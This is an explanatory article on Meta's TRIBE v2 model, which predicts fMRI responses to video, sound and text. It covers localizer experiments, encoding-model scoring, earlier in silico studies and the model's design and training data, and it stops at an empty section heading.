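# Reproducing classic neuroscience findings on a computer with Meta's TRIBE v2

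## Brain scans, localizer experiments and encoding models

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, is a neural network that predicts how an average human brain would respond in a scanner to video, sound and text. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used it to repeat classic neuroscience experiments on a computer. They gave the model pictures, sounds and sentences much like those once presented to volunteers in a scanner, and compared the predicted brain maps with recorded ones. The original experiments, most of them from the past thirty years, show which parts of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain) respond most to faces, places, bodies, written words or language.

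A recorded brain map measures neural activity less directly than it appears to. The scanner picks up a slow blood response to that activity, along with considerable noise. Researchers then subtract the response to one condition from the response to another, and usually average the result over people. A model that reproduces the map reproduces the combined result of all of these.

### What fMRI measures

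Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels widen and, within a few seconds, bring in more oxygen than the cells use. Blood with and without oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field, and the scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. After a brief stimulus, the signal takes about five seconds to peak (the hemodynamic delay) and several more to subside. fMRI is therefore fairly good at showing where activity rises but poor at showing when, because the signal is too slow to preserve the millisecond timing of neurons firing.

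The scanner divides the head into small cubes, or voxels, at most a few millimetres on a side, and takes a complete image every second or two, so each voxel yields a time series. Because everybody's cortex folds differently, researchers often project each person's data onto a standard model of the cortical surface. Each point on that surface is called a vertex, and a given vertex lies at roughly the same anatomical spot in every brain. TRIBE v2 predicts the signal at 20,484 vertices and at 8,802 voxels in structures below the cortex. Comparing whole maps doesn't require this much detail, so d'Ascoli and colleagues average the vertices within each of 360 cortical areas, or parcels, from an atlas that Matthew Glasser and colleagues published in 2016.

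All of these signals are noisy. A common measure of quality divides a voxel's mean signal by its standard deviation over time. *Individual Brain Charting* (Ponce, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports values above 50 in most of the cortex for the dataset that supplied the real maps in the TRIBE v2 comparison, which is good for such small voxels. But at a value of 50, the standard deviation is 2 percent of the mean signal, while a picture of a face typically changes the signal by about 1 percent. One voxel's response to one picture is therefore smaller than the noise, which comes from head movement, heartbeat, breathing, scanner drift and unrelated thoughts.

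Experimenters reduce this noise by repeating the stimulus and averaging the responses. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging *n* trials divides it by the square root of *n*, so sixteen presentations cut it to a quarter. Averaging over people reduces noise in the same way and also cancels individual differences, which leaves the group response. But a given region does not sit in exactly the same place in everyone, so the group average is less noisy than any single brain's response but also more blurred.

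### Localizers and contrast maps

Researchers run functional localizers because of that variation in location. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, point out that almost every typical participant has the well-known specialized regions in about the same place, but that anatomical landmarks are too imprecise to locate them in a new person. A localizer is a short standard experiment that identifies these regions by their function. Researchers present several kinds of stimulus and find the tissue that responds more to one kind than to another. Because laboratories use the same comparison, they can be reasonably confident that they are studying the same region.

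LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe a typical localizer experiment in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, whose recordings later became part of TRIBE v2's training data. Participants watched 16-second blocks, each with 20 images of one kind (places, faces, bodies, household objects or scrambled objects). Because the blood response is slow, the responses to successive images in a block add up to one large response. To stay awake and attentive, participants pressed a button whenever an image appeared twice in a row. Six scans of four and a half minutes each gave enough data to draw each participant's regions by hand.

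The arithmetic behind such a map is simple. Suppose that one small region responds to four kinds of picture as follows (the numbers are invented), in percent change of the BOLD signal from rest:

| Stimulus | Response | Response minus the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.8 | +1.1 |
| Places | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Bodies | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Words | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The region responds to every kind of picture, as most of the visual cortex does, so its response to faces alone would not single it out. The subtraction removes the responses common to all pictures, such as those to light, edges and the effort of looking, and leaves a clear preference for faces. Researchers make a contrast map for faces by repeating the subtraction at every vertex and colouring in the results.

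A contrast map shows the response to one set of stimuli relative to another, so the result depends on the comparison stimuli. This region's response to bodies is slightly negative against the average of the other three categories, but +0.3 against places alone. A careless reader of the second map might take the region for a body area. Two experiments with the same target but different comparison stimuli can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

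A z-score indicates how far to trust the difference of 1.1. It is roughly the difference divided by its standard error, which is the amount the difference would vary if one ran the experiment again. With a standard error of 0.25, the z-score is 4.4, and noise alone would produce a difference that large about once in a hundred thousand tries. With a standard error of 1.0, the z-score is 1.1, and noise alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. Because a z-score depends on the standard error, it does not measure how strongly a region responds. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and double the z-score, even if the brain's response stayed the same.

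With real recordings, the responses in the table come from a general linear model (GLM). For each condition, the analyst writes down a time course that is 1 while the stimulus is on and 0 otherwise, then smears it out with the standard shape of the blood response. The GLM treats the signal in each voxel as a weighted sum of these expected time courses:

signal = *b*₁ × (expected response to faces) + *b*₂ × (expected response to places) + … + noise

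Fitting the model finds the weights that leave the least signal unexplained. These weights are the estimated responses, and the size of the leftover noise gives their standard error. In *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping*, Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2018) also included terms for head movement, physiological noise, slow drift and small shifts in the timing of the blood response, to keep these from distorting the weights.

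Picking the voxels that responded most to faces and then measuring their response to faces in the same scans will overstate that response, because some of the voxels were selected by luck. Marvi and colleagues therefore choose voxels from the odd-numbered scans and measure them in the even-numbered ones, then do the reverse. Their localizer plays unrelated audio over the videos and finds 14 regions in 14 minutes, while the usual separate localizers take more than an hour. Their 20 participants had to answer questions about the audio only, yet the visual regions still responded selectively. This gives some reassurance, at least for vision, about simulating these experiments with a model that has no task to perform.

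### How researchers found the regions

The best known of the regions is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people and found, in 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus that was significantly more active for faces than for common objects. This alone would not prove much, since faces differ from objects in many ways. The researchers therefore marked the area in each person and ran further tests on it, with five people per test. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, which counts against a preference for contrast or brightness, and more to faces than to houses. In a different five people, it also responded more to faces than to hands, so a general preference for human body parts would not explain the result. Researchers now routinely use essentially this procedure as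 a localizer.

A year later Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher described the parahippocampal place area, which lies nearby, towards the middle of the brain. It became very active when people looked at photographs of scenes, but not when they looked at faces or objects. A grassy field produced as strong a response as a furnished room, according to MIT News' *Area of brain found to play role in perception of surroundings*. When people saw the furniture from a room on a blank background, the response was less than half as strong as it was to the empty room. The region seems to respond more to the layout of a space than to the things in it.

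Laurent Cohen, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published evidence for the visual word-form area in 2000. They showed words to the left or right of the point of gaze to five healthy readers and two patients with damage to the rear part of the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The case for the area rested largely on the finding that, in the healthy readers, the same patch of the left fusiform gyrus responded wherever the word appeared. Present-day localizers instead look for a stronger response to words than to other images. In the 2026 paper *Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words*, for instance, participants saw text, faces, limbs and strings in an invented alphabet with matched visual features. The invented letters are there to rule out a response to any string of small shapes, and the faces and limbs help to separate the word area from its neighbours.

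In 2001, Paul Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues identified the extrastriate body area, which lies on the side of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. In every participant they tested, the area responded more to images of human bodies and body parts than to a wide range of other images.

Language needs a different sort of comparison because a sentence is at once a string of letters or sounds, a set of meaningful words and a grammatical structure. In 2010, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues established what is now a standard localizer, in which people read sentences and strings of pronounceable non-words. Subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences removes the effect of perceiving letters and leaves the effects of word meaning and grammar. Subtracting the response to word lists instead also removes the effect of word meaning, so what remains should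 reflect the combining of words into a sentence. The reading task that Pinho and colleagues used allows both comparisons and a few more. Each sequence shows ten items one after another, for 0.4 seconds each. The items form a complex sentence, a simple sentence, a list of words, a list of pseudowords, a list of consonant strings or a "jabberwocky" sentence, which keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with nonsense. A participant who completed all six scans saw 60 sequences of each kind.

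### The Individual Brain Charting dataset

That reading task belongs to Individual Brain Charting (IBC), the public dataset that d'Ascoli and colleagues used to check their simulated maps. The project began in 2014 near Paris and scans the same small group of people on many tasks in the same machine. Most fMRI studies scan one group on one task, so comparing brain responses to faces and arithmetic also means comparing different people in different scanners. IBC's original group had twelve members, ten men and two women, who were between 26 and 40 years old when they joined.

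After its fifth release, which Ponce and colleagues describe, the dataset holds 67 tasks and 530 contrasts, with up to 40 hours of scanning per person. The tasks range from finger tapping and gambling to navigating a virtual German town. In *Individual Brain Charting*, EBRAINS, which hosts the data, lists testing AI models of brain activity among the dataset's uses. The dataset is attractive for this purpose because researchers can test a model that has learned to predict responses to films against dozens of controlled experiments at once, all with known outcomes.

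One of these experiments, called FaceBody, is the localizer for faces, places, bodies and written characters. It shows blocks of twelve images from one of ten subcategories (adult and child faces, corridors and houses, whole bodies and limbs, and so on), while participants watch for an image that reappears mirrored. The experiment takes about half an hour in the scanner. Participants had begun to drop out before this experiment was run, and only nine did it. Nine is few for a group average, although the amount of data per person partly makes up for that. Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2020), in *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, second release of high-resolution fMRI data*, note that variation within a person is one reason fMRI results are hard to replicate, and that more data from each person can make group results more reliable.

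The founders of IBC wanted detailed maps of individual brains, without the blur that comes from averaging, but d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the participants because their model predicts an average brain. The IBC data partly support this choice. Ponce and colleagues analysed 2,042 contrast maps from twelve people and found that the experimental condition mostly accounted for more of the variation than the identity of the person, especially in visual and auditory cortex. But identity also had a significant effect throughout the brain, so averaging removes real differences between people.

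### Encoding models and their score

A localizer compares a region's responses to a few categories. An encoding model predicts the brain's response to any stimulus of the right type, including ones never presented to a person in a scanner. Most encoding models have two parts. A neural network built for another purpose, such as recognizing objects or predicting the next word, turns the stimulus into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A linear regression then finds, for each voxel, the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the recorded signal, with a shift of a few seconds for the hemodynamic delay. Researchers usually fit a separate model for each person, which requires hours of recordings. LeBel and colleagues had eight participants each listen to 27 stories, a little over six hours in all, and three of them heard another 57. TRIBE v2 replaces the regression with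 a larger network and is trained on many people's recordings together.

To test an encoding model, researchers hold back some films or stories during training, let the model predict the responses to them, and compare prediction with recording. The usual score is the Pearson correlation. If *p* is the predicted signal at each moment and *m* the measured one, it is

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

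where *p̄* and *m̄* are the means over time. The score is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in perfect proportion, around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one is the mirror image of the other. d'Ascoli and colleagues compute it for each participant and parcel, average the results, and call the average the encoding score.

Good scores look low to an outsider. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition among 263 teams with a mean correlation of 0.21. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is noise in the recordings, which no model could predict. The Human Connectome Project, a large American scanning study, used an unusually powerful scanner to record people watching films. Even in those data, the median participant's recording correlates with the group response at only about 0.2. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how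 well one person's brain responses predict another's in the same data.

The score can also overstate how well a model predicts brain activity. Scanner signals drift slowly over a session, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that a model which takes in long stretches of time can learn to follow the drift, which raises its correlation in areas where it predicts little else. They removed the drift before training, even though this markedly lowered their scores. The correlation also does not measure whether a model gets the size of a response right, because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the spread. A model that predicted every rise and fall at a tenth of its true height would still score a perfect 1.

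For the simulated experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues apply the same formula across parcels rather than across time. They take a contrast map, such as faces minus other categories, and correlate the predicted and measured z-scores across the 360 parcels. This spatial correlation is high when the parcels that stand out in the real map also stand out in the simulated one. Like the correlation over time, it ignores the overall size of the values, so a simulated map can closely match the real pattern even when the predicted preference for faces is far too weak or too strong.

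## What an in silico experiment is, and earlier examples

In an in silico experiment, researchers use an encoding model in place of a participant. They fit the model to recorded brain responses, give it new stimuli, and analyse its predictions as if they came from a scanner.

Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, proposed the method for language research to avoid an old trade-off between experimental control and natural language. Controlled experiments are easy to interpret, but they often use fewer than 100 words per condition, and a result may depend on peculiarities of those words. Stories and podcasts are closer to ordinary language, but so much varies at once that the recordings have little statistical power for any particular question. Jain and colleagues suggest training a model on the stories and then running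 the controlled comparison on the model, with as many words as the researcher wants.

A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let *f*(*S*) be a voxel's true response to a stimulus *S*, and let the model's prediction be *g*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) + *e*(*S*), where *e* is the model's error. A scanner experiment estimates *f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*) for two conditions *A* and *B*. The simulation gives

*g*(*A*) − *g*(*B*) = [*f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*)] + [*e*(*A*) − *e*(*B*)]

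An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out, but one that differs between them appears in the contrast map and looks just like a brain response. Simulating more stimuli makes the result depend less on the choice of examples but does not remove an error that affects a whole condition.

The word "simulation" can also suggest a model in which equations for neurons and their connections generate the activity. An encoding model contains no such neurons. d'Ascoli and colleagues state that theirs comes from mapping recorded responses onto existing AI networks, so it can't be used to test the effect of cutting a synapse or adding a drug. Decoding runs in the opposite direction to encoding, from brain activity to the picture or sentence that caused it. Re-analysing old scans can only compare conditions that somebody recorded. An in silico experiment can go beyond those conditions, but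 only by extrapolating, because everything the model has learned about the brain comes from old scans.

### Recovering, predicting and measuring

Researchers can use a simulation to reproduce a result that scanner experiments have already established, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did with the face and place regions. They can also use it to predict a result that nobody has measured, and can then test the prediction by recording from new participants.

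Recovering a known result is a sensible check, but it is easy to pass. Because the researchers know what the map should look like, they can keep adjusting the stimuli and the analysis until it appears, even if they don't intend to cheat. A prediction that nobody tests avoids this problem only because there is no measurement to contradict it.

Measuring afterwards is the strongest test, partly because the answer does not exist when the model makes its prediction. The usual way of choosing stimuli makes the test even harder. If researchers take the 250 sentences with the highest predicted response out of nearly two million, they will include many whose response the model happens to overestimate. The selected sentences also tend to be unlike most of the training data, so they test the model where it is most likely to be wrong. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates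 Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports, from recordings in monkeys, that this kind of test can even distinguish between models that seem to predict brain activity equally well.

### Simulating published language experiments

Jain and colleagues describe four simulations of published language experiments. The encoding models were built from scans of seven or eight people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Each simulation was checked against the published result, not a new recording.

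One simulation repeated an earlier study's comparison of concrete and abstract words, using the original word lists and an online tool called BOLDpredictions. For all eight people, the tool predicted stronger responses to concrete words in many voxels. Some of these voxels were in regions the original study had also found, such as the angular gyri towards the back of the brain, but other regions appeared only in the original study or only in the simulation. Such a mismatch is hard to interpret, because the model may be wrong or the original result may not hold outside a task in which people read isolated words and press buttons.

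Another simulation extended an experiment on where the brain combines two words into one meaning. The original experiment compared phrases such as "red boat" with a non-word followed by a noun, using 25 nouns and six colour adjectives. For the simulation, researchers predicted responses to more than 147,000 phrases, then replaced the first word with a non-word and calculated how much each voxel's predicted response changed. Both regions from the original study were sensitive to this change, as were several others, including part of the right parietal lobe, which other studies of phrases had also implicated.

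The remaining two simulations concern how long the brain retains what it has heard. When experimenters scramble a story, auditory cortex is sensitive only to its order over short stretches, while parietal and frontal regions depend on much longer ones. The simulation reproduced this increase from temporal to parietal cortex, though some frontal regions seemed to depend on shorter stretches than in the original experiment.

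The same encoding models failed to reproduce how the brain forgets earlier context. In the original experiment, all brain regions dropped an irrelevant earlier passage at about the same rate. In the simulation, regions that work over long stretches dropped it more slowly. The researchers traced the discrepancy to the language model that supplied the embeddings. Each of the model's units dropped earlier text at a rate tied to the length of text it tracked. When the researchers shuffled fixed-length chunks of the story, the language model predicted a passage worse with the wrong preceding text than with none, because it retained irrelevant context. Without the published experiment for comparison, this property of the language model would have looked like a discovery about the brain.

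### Searching for exceptions and new regions

Researchers have recorded the fusiform face area's response to hundreds of images, but a single non-face that activated it more strongly than any face would seriously challenge the claim that it prefers faces. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues used encoding models to look for such an image. They showed 185 photographs to four people, at least 20 times each over about ten hours of scanning per person, and modelled the average response of the face, body and place regions. The models' predictions for a person and photographs left out of the fitting correlated with the recordings at 0.82 on average. This correlation is far higher than the scores for films because each value averages a whole region over many viewings. Professors who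 had published extensively on this part of the brain predicted the same responses with a correlation of 0.77. Within a single category, such as faces alone, the correlation was 0.39 for the models and 0.23 for the professors.

Ratan Murty and colleagues then ran about 3.5 million images through the models and looked at the 5,000 with the highest predicted response for each region. All of them belonged to the expected category. Even after they removed the database of labelled faces, the top images for the face area all contained faces. They had planned to scan people viewing any exceptions but found none, so no new recording tested the prediction.

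The researchers tested whether the search was bound to confirm the regions' preferences because a localizer had used those preferences to pick out the regions. They selected units in an image-recognition network that responded more to faces than to the other localizer images, and put them through the same procedure. For those units, 85 percent of the top images were not faces, so the search can expose a false preference, though perhaps not every one. The models were trained on naturalistic photographs, and Ratan Murty and colleagues expect them to do poorly on line drawings and other abstract images, so the search could have missed exceptions among such images.

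In *MindSimulator*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for brain regions that standard localizers do not cover. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in a high-field scanner. Like an image generator, their model starts from random noise, so it produces a slightly different brain response each time, much as a person's response to the same photograph varies between viewings.

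Bao and colleagues first tried to recover known regions in one participant, using the 100 photographs that an image classifier ranked as most typical of each category. Compared with that participant's real localizer, MindSimulator's accuracy was 92 percent for bodies and 53 percent for places, while a linear model's was 46 and 32 percent. With 1,000 photographs, MindSimulator's accuracy fell to 64 and 34 percent. They link the drop to the less typical photographs in the larger set. Sample size probably matters too, because more voxels pass a significance test as the data grow. Researchers can generate unlimited synthetic data, so the extent of a simulated region depends partly on how much they choose to generate.

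Bao and colleagues then mapped regions for surfers, planes, food and beds. Other groups had already reported food-selective regions from real recordings. The only check on the surfer region used synthetic data. The researchers took a simulated response to a picture of a surfer, set the region's 1,017 voxels to negative values and passed the result to a decoder, which reconstructed a picture without the surfer or the sea. This is weak support, because the decoder and the simulator learned from the same dataset and could share its biases. The mapped regions also tend to be split into disconnected pieces, which Bao and colleagues attribute to related concepts, such as the people and water that usually appear with surfers. Without new scans, it is hard to tell a surfer region from several regions that respond to people or water. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the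 Whole Brain* (Hwang, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar search for new hypotheses beyond visual cortex.

### Predictions that researchers then measured

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tested their model's predictions with new brain scans. They first scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They then fitted a linear model to predict the average response of the language regions in the left hemisphere from the embeddings of GPT2-XL, an early large language model. On held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38. Noise in the recordings would limit even a perfect model to about 0.56.

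The researchers ran about 1.8 million sentences through this model and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. The sentences meant to drive the network were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while those meant to suppress it were bland, such as "We were sitting on the couch."

Three new participants read both sets, mixed in with the original 1,000 sentences, and the prediction held. The response to the "drive" sentences was 85.7 percent higher than to the original sentences, and the response to the "suppress" sentences was 97.5 percent lower. When four more people read the sentences grouped into blocks, the "drive" sentences still produced the highest response and the "suppress" sentences the lowest, but the differences shrank to 12.9 percent higher and 56.6 percent lower. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size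 depends heavily on the design. Predicted and recorded responses to the 1,000 original sentences correlated at only 0.30 in the new participants, but the experiment could still succeed because it averaged over hundreds of sentences.

Tuckute and colleagues also rewrote random sentences to raise or lower the predicted response. In two participants, the "drive" sentences raised the response by 57 percent, but the "suppress" sentences did not lower it. Many of the rewritten sentences resembled word lists, which the training data did not include. The model still predicted responses to them, and only scanning showed that the predictions were wrong.

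Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) studied how visual areas differ from one another in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. They fitted separate models for eight visual areas in each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They then simulated each person's response to all 73,000 photographs, about seven times as many as any one person had seen. From these, they searched for photographs that would raise or lower two areas' responses together, or raise one while lowering the other. The clearest pattern came from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, which lies further along the visual pathway. Fine texture, such as foliage, raised the predicted response of V1 and lowered that of V4. Objects on a plain background, such as an aeroplane against the sky, did the reverse.

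Gifford and colleagues showed the selected photographs to six new people. They had predicted how V1's and V4's responses would each change for four kinds of photograph, and seven of the eight predicted changes appeared. The exception was V4's response to the photographs meant to raise it while lowering V1's. Sets of photographs chosen to make the detailed response patterns of the two areas more or less alike also worked as predicted. The researchers tested only V1 and V4 in this way, so their findings about the face, body and place regions still come only from simulation. Their models were good, accounting for 78 percent of the variation in V1's responses to new photographs and 53 percent in V4's, after allowing for noise. For artificial images, the figures fell to 61 and 39 percent.

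In mice, researchers can compare predicted and recorded activity neuron by neuron, without relying on a slow blood signal. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice that watched natural videos. They then adapted it to new mice using their responses to videos. Three of the new mice also saw moving noise patterns and flashing dots, neither of which was used in the training. These are standard stimuli for finding the orientation and position that a neuron prefers.

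The recordings, which covered about 30,000 neurons, largely confirmed the predictions for neurons with a clear preference. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest predicted orientation tuning, the median gap between predicted and recorded preference was 4 degrees, compared with about 45 for random guessing. With a looser threshold that included 43 percent of the neurons, the gap was 7 degrees. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers could measure such preferences in a validated model and spend the recording time on something else. This seems reasonable for these stimuli and visual areas, but only because the team had already checked the model against recordings of these preferences.

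### Disturbing one region

A researcher may also want to know what would happen if activity in one part of the brain changed while the stimulus stayed the same. *Noema* (Adeli, 2026) describes a model of visual cortex, released on 1 December 2026, that can simulate this. The user gives the model an image and alters the activity that Noema predicts for one region, and the model predicts how the other regions would respond.

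Adeli checked these predictions against existing recordings, without stimulating anyone's brain. A person's brain response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next, and some regions tend to vary together. When Adeli disturbed Noema and a linear model in the same way, Noema reproduced these correlations more closely.

A correlation of this kind does not show what causes what. Activity in two regions may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because a third region or drowsiness affects both. If the cause is shared, disturbing one region need not change the other. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) defines a model as having perturbational validity if it preserves the rule by which an outside input changes the brain's activity. Most tests of brain models score reconstruction, short-term forecasting or classification, and do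 not check for this. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact. Confirming one would take an experiment that stimulates a region, for instance with magnetic pulses, and records the response in the others.

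## How TRIBE v2 predicts an average brain's response

When a researcher gives TRIBE v2 a film clip, the software separates it into pictures, sound and a transcript with a time for each word. Three existing AI networks turn these into embeddings. A fourth network, which d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on brain recordings, uses the embeddings to predict the BOLD signal at every vertex for every second of the clip.

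### From a film clip to embeddings

V-JEPA 2, a Meta network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, processes the images. Every half second, it receives 64 frames covering the previous four seconds. It produces a list of numbers for each small patch of the picture, and d'Ascoli and colleagues average these lists across patches to keep the data manageable. The average can still reflect that a woman is walking through a doorway, but it largely loses where in the picture she is, which should hurt predictions most in the early visual areas.

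The sound goes to Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech network, in 60-second chunks. The network produces 50 embeddings per second, which the software reduces to two per second. The words go to Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. The model receives each word along with the 1,024 words before it, so the embedding of "morning" depends on the conversation so far. If several words fall in the same half second, the software adds their embeddings.

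All three networks are frozen, so their weights stay fixed while the rest of TRIBE v2 trains. The model can therefore learn from brain recordings which features of the embeddings matter for each part of the cortex, but it can't add a feature that the embeddings lack. If two pictures have the same embedding, TRIBE v2 will predict the same response to both, even if a real brain responds to them differently.

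Each network has many layers, and each layer represents the clip differently, usually more abstractly in the later layers. For each network, d'Ascoli and colleagues average neighbouring layers in groups, join the averages and compress them to 384 numbers with a linear map trained with the rest of the model. Pictures, sound and words together give 3 × 384 = 1,152 numbers for each half second.

A researcher can also supply a sound file or a text file alone. According to Meta's *TRIBE v2*, the page that accompanies the download, the software converts text to speech and then transcribes the speech to find when each word occurs. The model therefore treats a text file as something heard rather than read. It receives words as print only if they appear in a picture or video, which V-JEPA 2 processes.

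### Combining the embeddings over time

The brain's response at a given second depends on more than one half second of film, because the blood response is slow and a greeting can mean something different after a quarrel. TRIBE v2 therefore uses a transformer, a type of network that updates its description of each moment by mixing in information from other moments, in proportions that depend on the content. The transformer has eight layers, each with eight such mixtures, and processes 100 seconds at a time as 200 half-second steps. It then averages neighbouring steps to give one description per second, the rate to which d'Ascoli and colleagues resampled all the recordings.

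TRIBE v2 also builds in the hemodynamic delay. To predict the scan from second 0 to second 100, the model receives the film from second −5 to second 95. This lines up the woman's greeting at second 40 with the scan at second 45, when the response to it should be near its peak. The transformer still has to learn how the response rises and falls around that point.

The model mixes information both forward and backward in time, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) make clear in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, for which they retrained the same architecture on other data. Its prediction for second 45 can therefore draw on scenes that come later in the window, which a real brain could not have seen yet. This probably does little harm with films. In a simulated localizer, however, the predicted response to a face could in principle depend slightly on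 the next picture. Showing the pictures in random order helps to cancel out any such effect.

Classic experiments pose another problem because most of them use only one kind of input. A photograph flashed on a screen has no soundtrack, and a model trained mostly on television could have learned to rely on the dialogue. d'Ascoli and colleagues guard against this with modality dropout. During training, they blank out each of the three inputs with a probability of 0.3, and draw again if all three would disappear. The model therefore receives all three inputs in about 35 percent of cases and only one in about 19 percent, so it is regularly trained to predict from pictures, sound or words alone.

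### Predicting for one person or for an average

The last step is linear. For each vertex, the model multiplies the transformer's 1,152 output numbers by that vertex's own weights and adds up the results. Each person in the training data has a separate output layer with 1,152 × 20,484, or nearly 24 million, weights. The model uses the same transformer for everyone, apart from a short learned code that identifies whose recording it is predicting. This lets the model use everyone's data to learn how films generally relate to brain activity, while the output layers allow for differences in where and how strongly each person responds.

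The model has no output layer for a new person, and researchers who simulate an experiment usually want a group response. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore added one more output layer, for an "unseen subject". In a random 10 percent of training cases, the model bypasses the person's own layer and predicts the recording with this one. Because this layer learns from everybody's recordings, it can't specialize in any one person.

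It tends towards the average because training minimizes the squared error. Suppose that two people's signals at the same vertex and moment are 0.2 and 0.8, and that the model must give a single prediction *p* for both. The total error is

(0.2 − *p*)² + (0.8 − *p*)²

which is smallest when *p* = 0.5, although neither person had that response. With more people, the best single prediction is still the mean. The same reasoning applies to noise. The model cannot predict a heartbeat or a stray thought from the film, so the best it can do is to predict the response that remains once these average out.

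D'Ascoli and colleagues used this unseen-subject mode for all their simulated experiments. Its predictions blur regions whose position varies from person to person, as an average of real scans does. The predicted values are in standard deviations, not percentages of signal change, because d'Ascoli and colleagues rescaled each vertex's signal by its standard deviation within each session before training. A prediction of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above that vertex's usual level.

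### The people behind the average

The training recordings come from 25 people. Another 695 took part in the four datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues set aside for testing.

| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | What participants watched or heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | The series *Friends* and four films |
| LeBel | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Spoken stories |
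| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second video clips |
| Wen | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent videos |
| **All training data** | | **25** | **451.6** | |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | An audiobook |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Film clips |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | Full-length films |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
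| **All test data** | | **695** | **666.1** | |

Many reports give a much larger number for training. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* states that Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, and heise online's *Meta FAIR* also puts the training group at more than 700. The mistake is easy to make, because the abstract by d'Ascoli and colleagues describes "a unified dataset of over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects" without mentioning that most of it was for testing. Both figures appear in the Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a page that documents the model for users of an outside toolbox.

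The division makes sense because earlier work had suggested that many hours from a few people are better for training than a little from many, while testing requires many people to get a reliable group response. But it also means that the "average brain" comes from a small and uneven group. Four people supplied 60 percent of the training hours, mostly by watching *Friends*, and the recordings of speech without pictures come from only eight people.

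d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the clips in BoldMoments, one of the training datasets, as videos with sound, and list audio among the inputs. But Zhao and colleagues, who used recordings from the same dataset, state that participants watched the clips in silence. If Zhao and colleagues are right, about 62 hours of training paired brain responses with embeddings of sounds that participants never heard. This would tend to weaken what the model learned about sound, although the other datasets include many recordings of people who did hear the soundtrack.

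### What Meta released

Meta released the model's weights, code and paper on 26 March 2026, along with an online demonstration. The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, allows anyone to use and adapt the work for non-commercial purposes if they credit it. Training a new version requires separate permission to download Llama 3.2.

Meta's announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and claims a "70x resolution increase" over similar models. The published dimensions do not support that figure if the comparison is with the first TRIBE, which predicted the average signal in each of 1,000 parcels. TRIBE v2 predicts values for 20,484 vertices on the cortex and 8,802 voxels below it, a total of 29,286, or about 29 times as many. The Decoder reports that the new model predicts 70,000 voxels, which would explain the claim, but d'Ascoli and colleagues describe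 no such output. The increase is closer to 20 times for the downloadable model, since Meta's page for it describes predictions for the cortex only.

The number of outputs also overstates how much detail the maps contain. Every vertex's prediction is a weighted sum of the same 1,152 numbers, so a predicted map can combine at most 1,152 independent spatial patterns. d'Ascoli and colleagues also averaged the signal within 3 millimetres of each vertex when they prepared the recordings. TRIBE v2's maps are still much more detailed than those of the first version, which couldn't separate a face-selective patch from its neighbours when both fell within the same parcel.

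### Accuracy on films and stories

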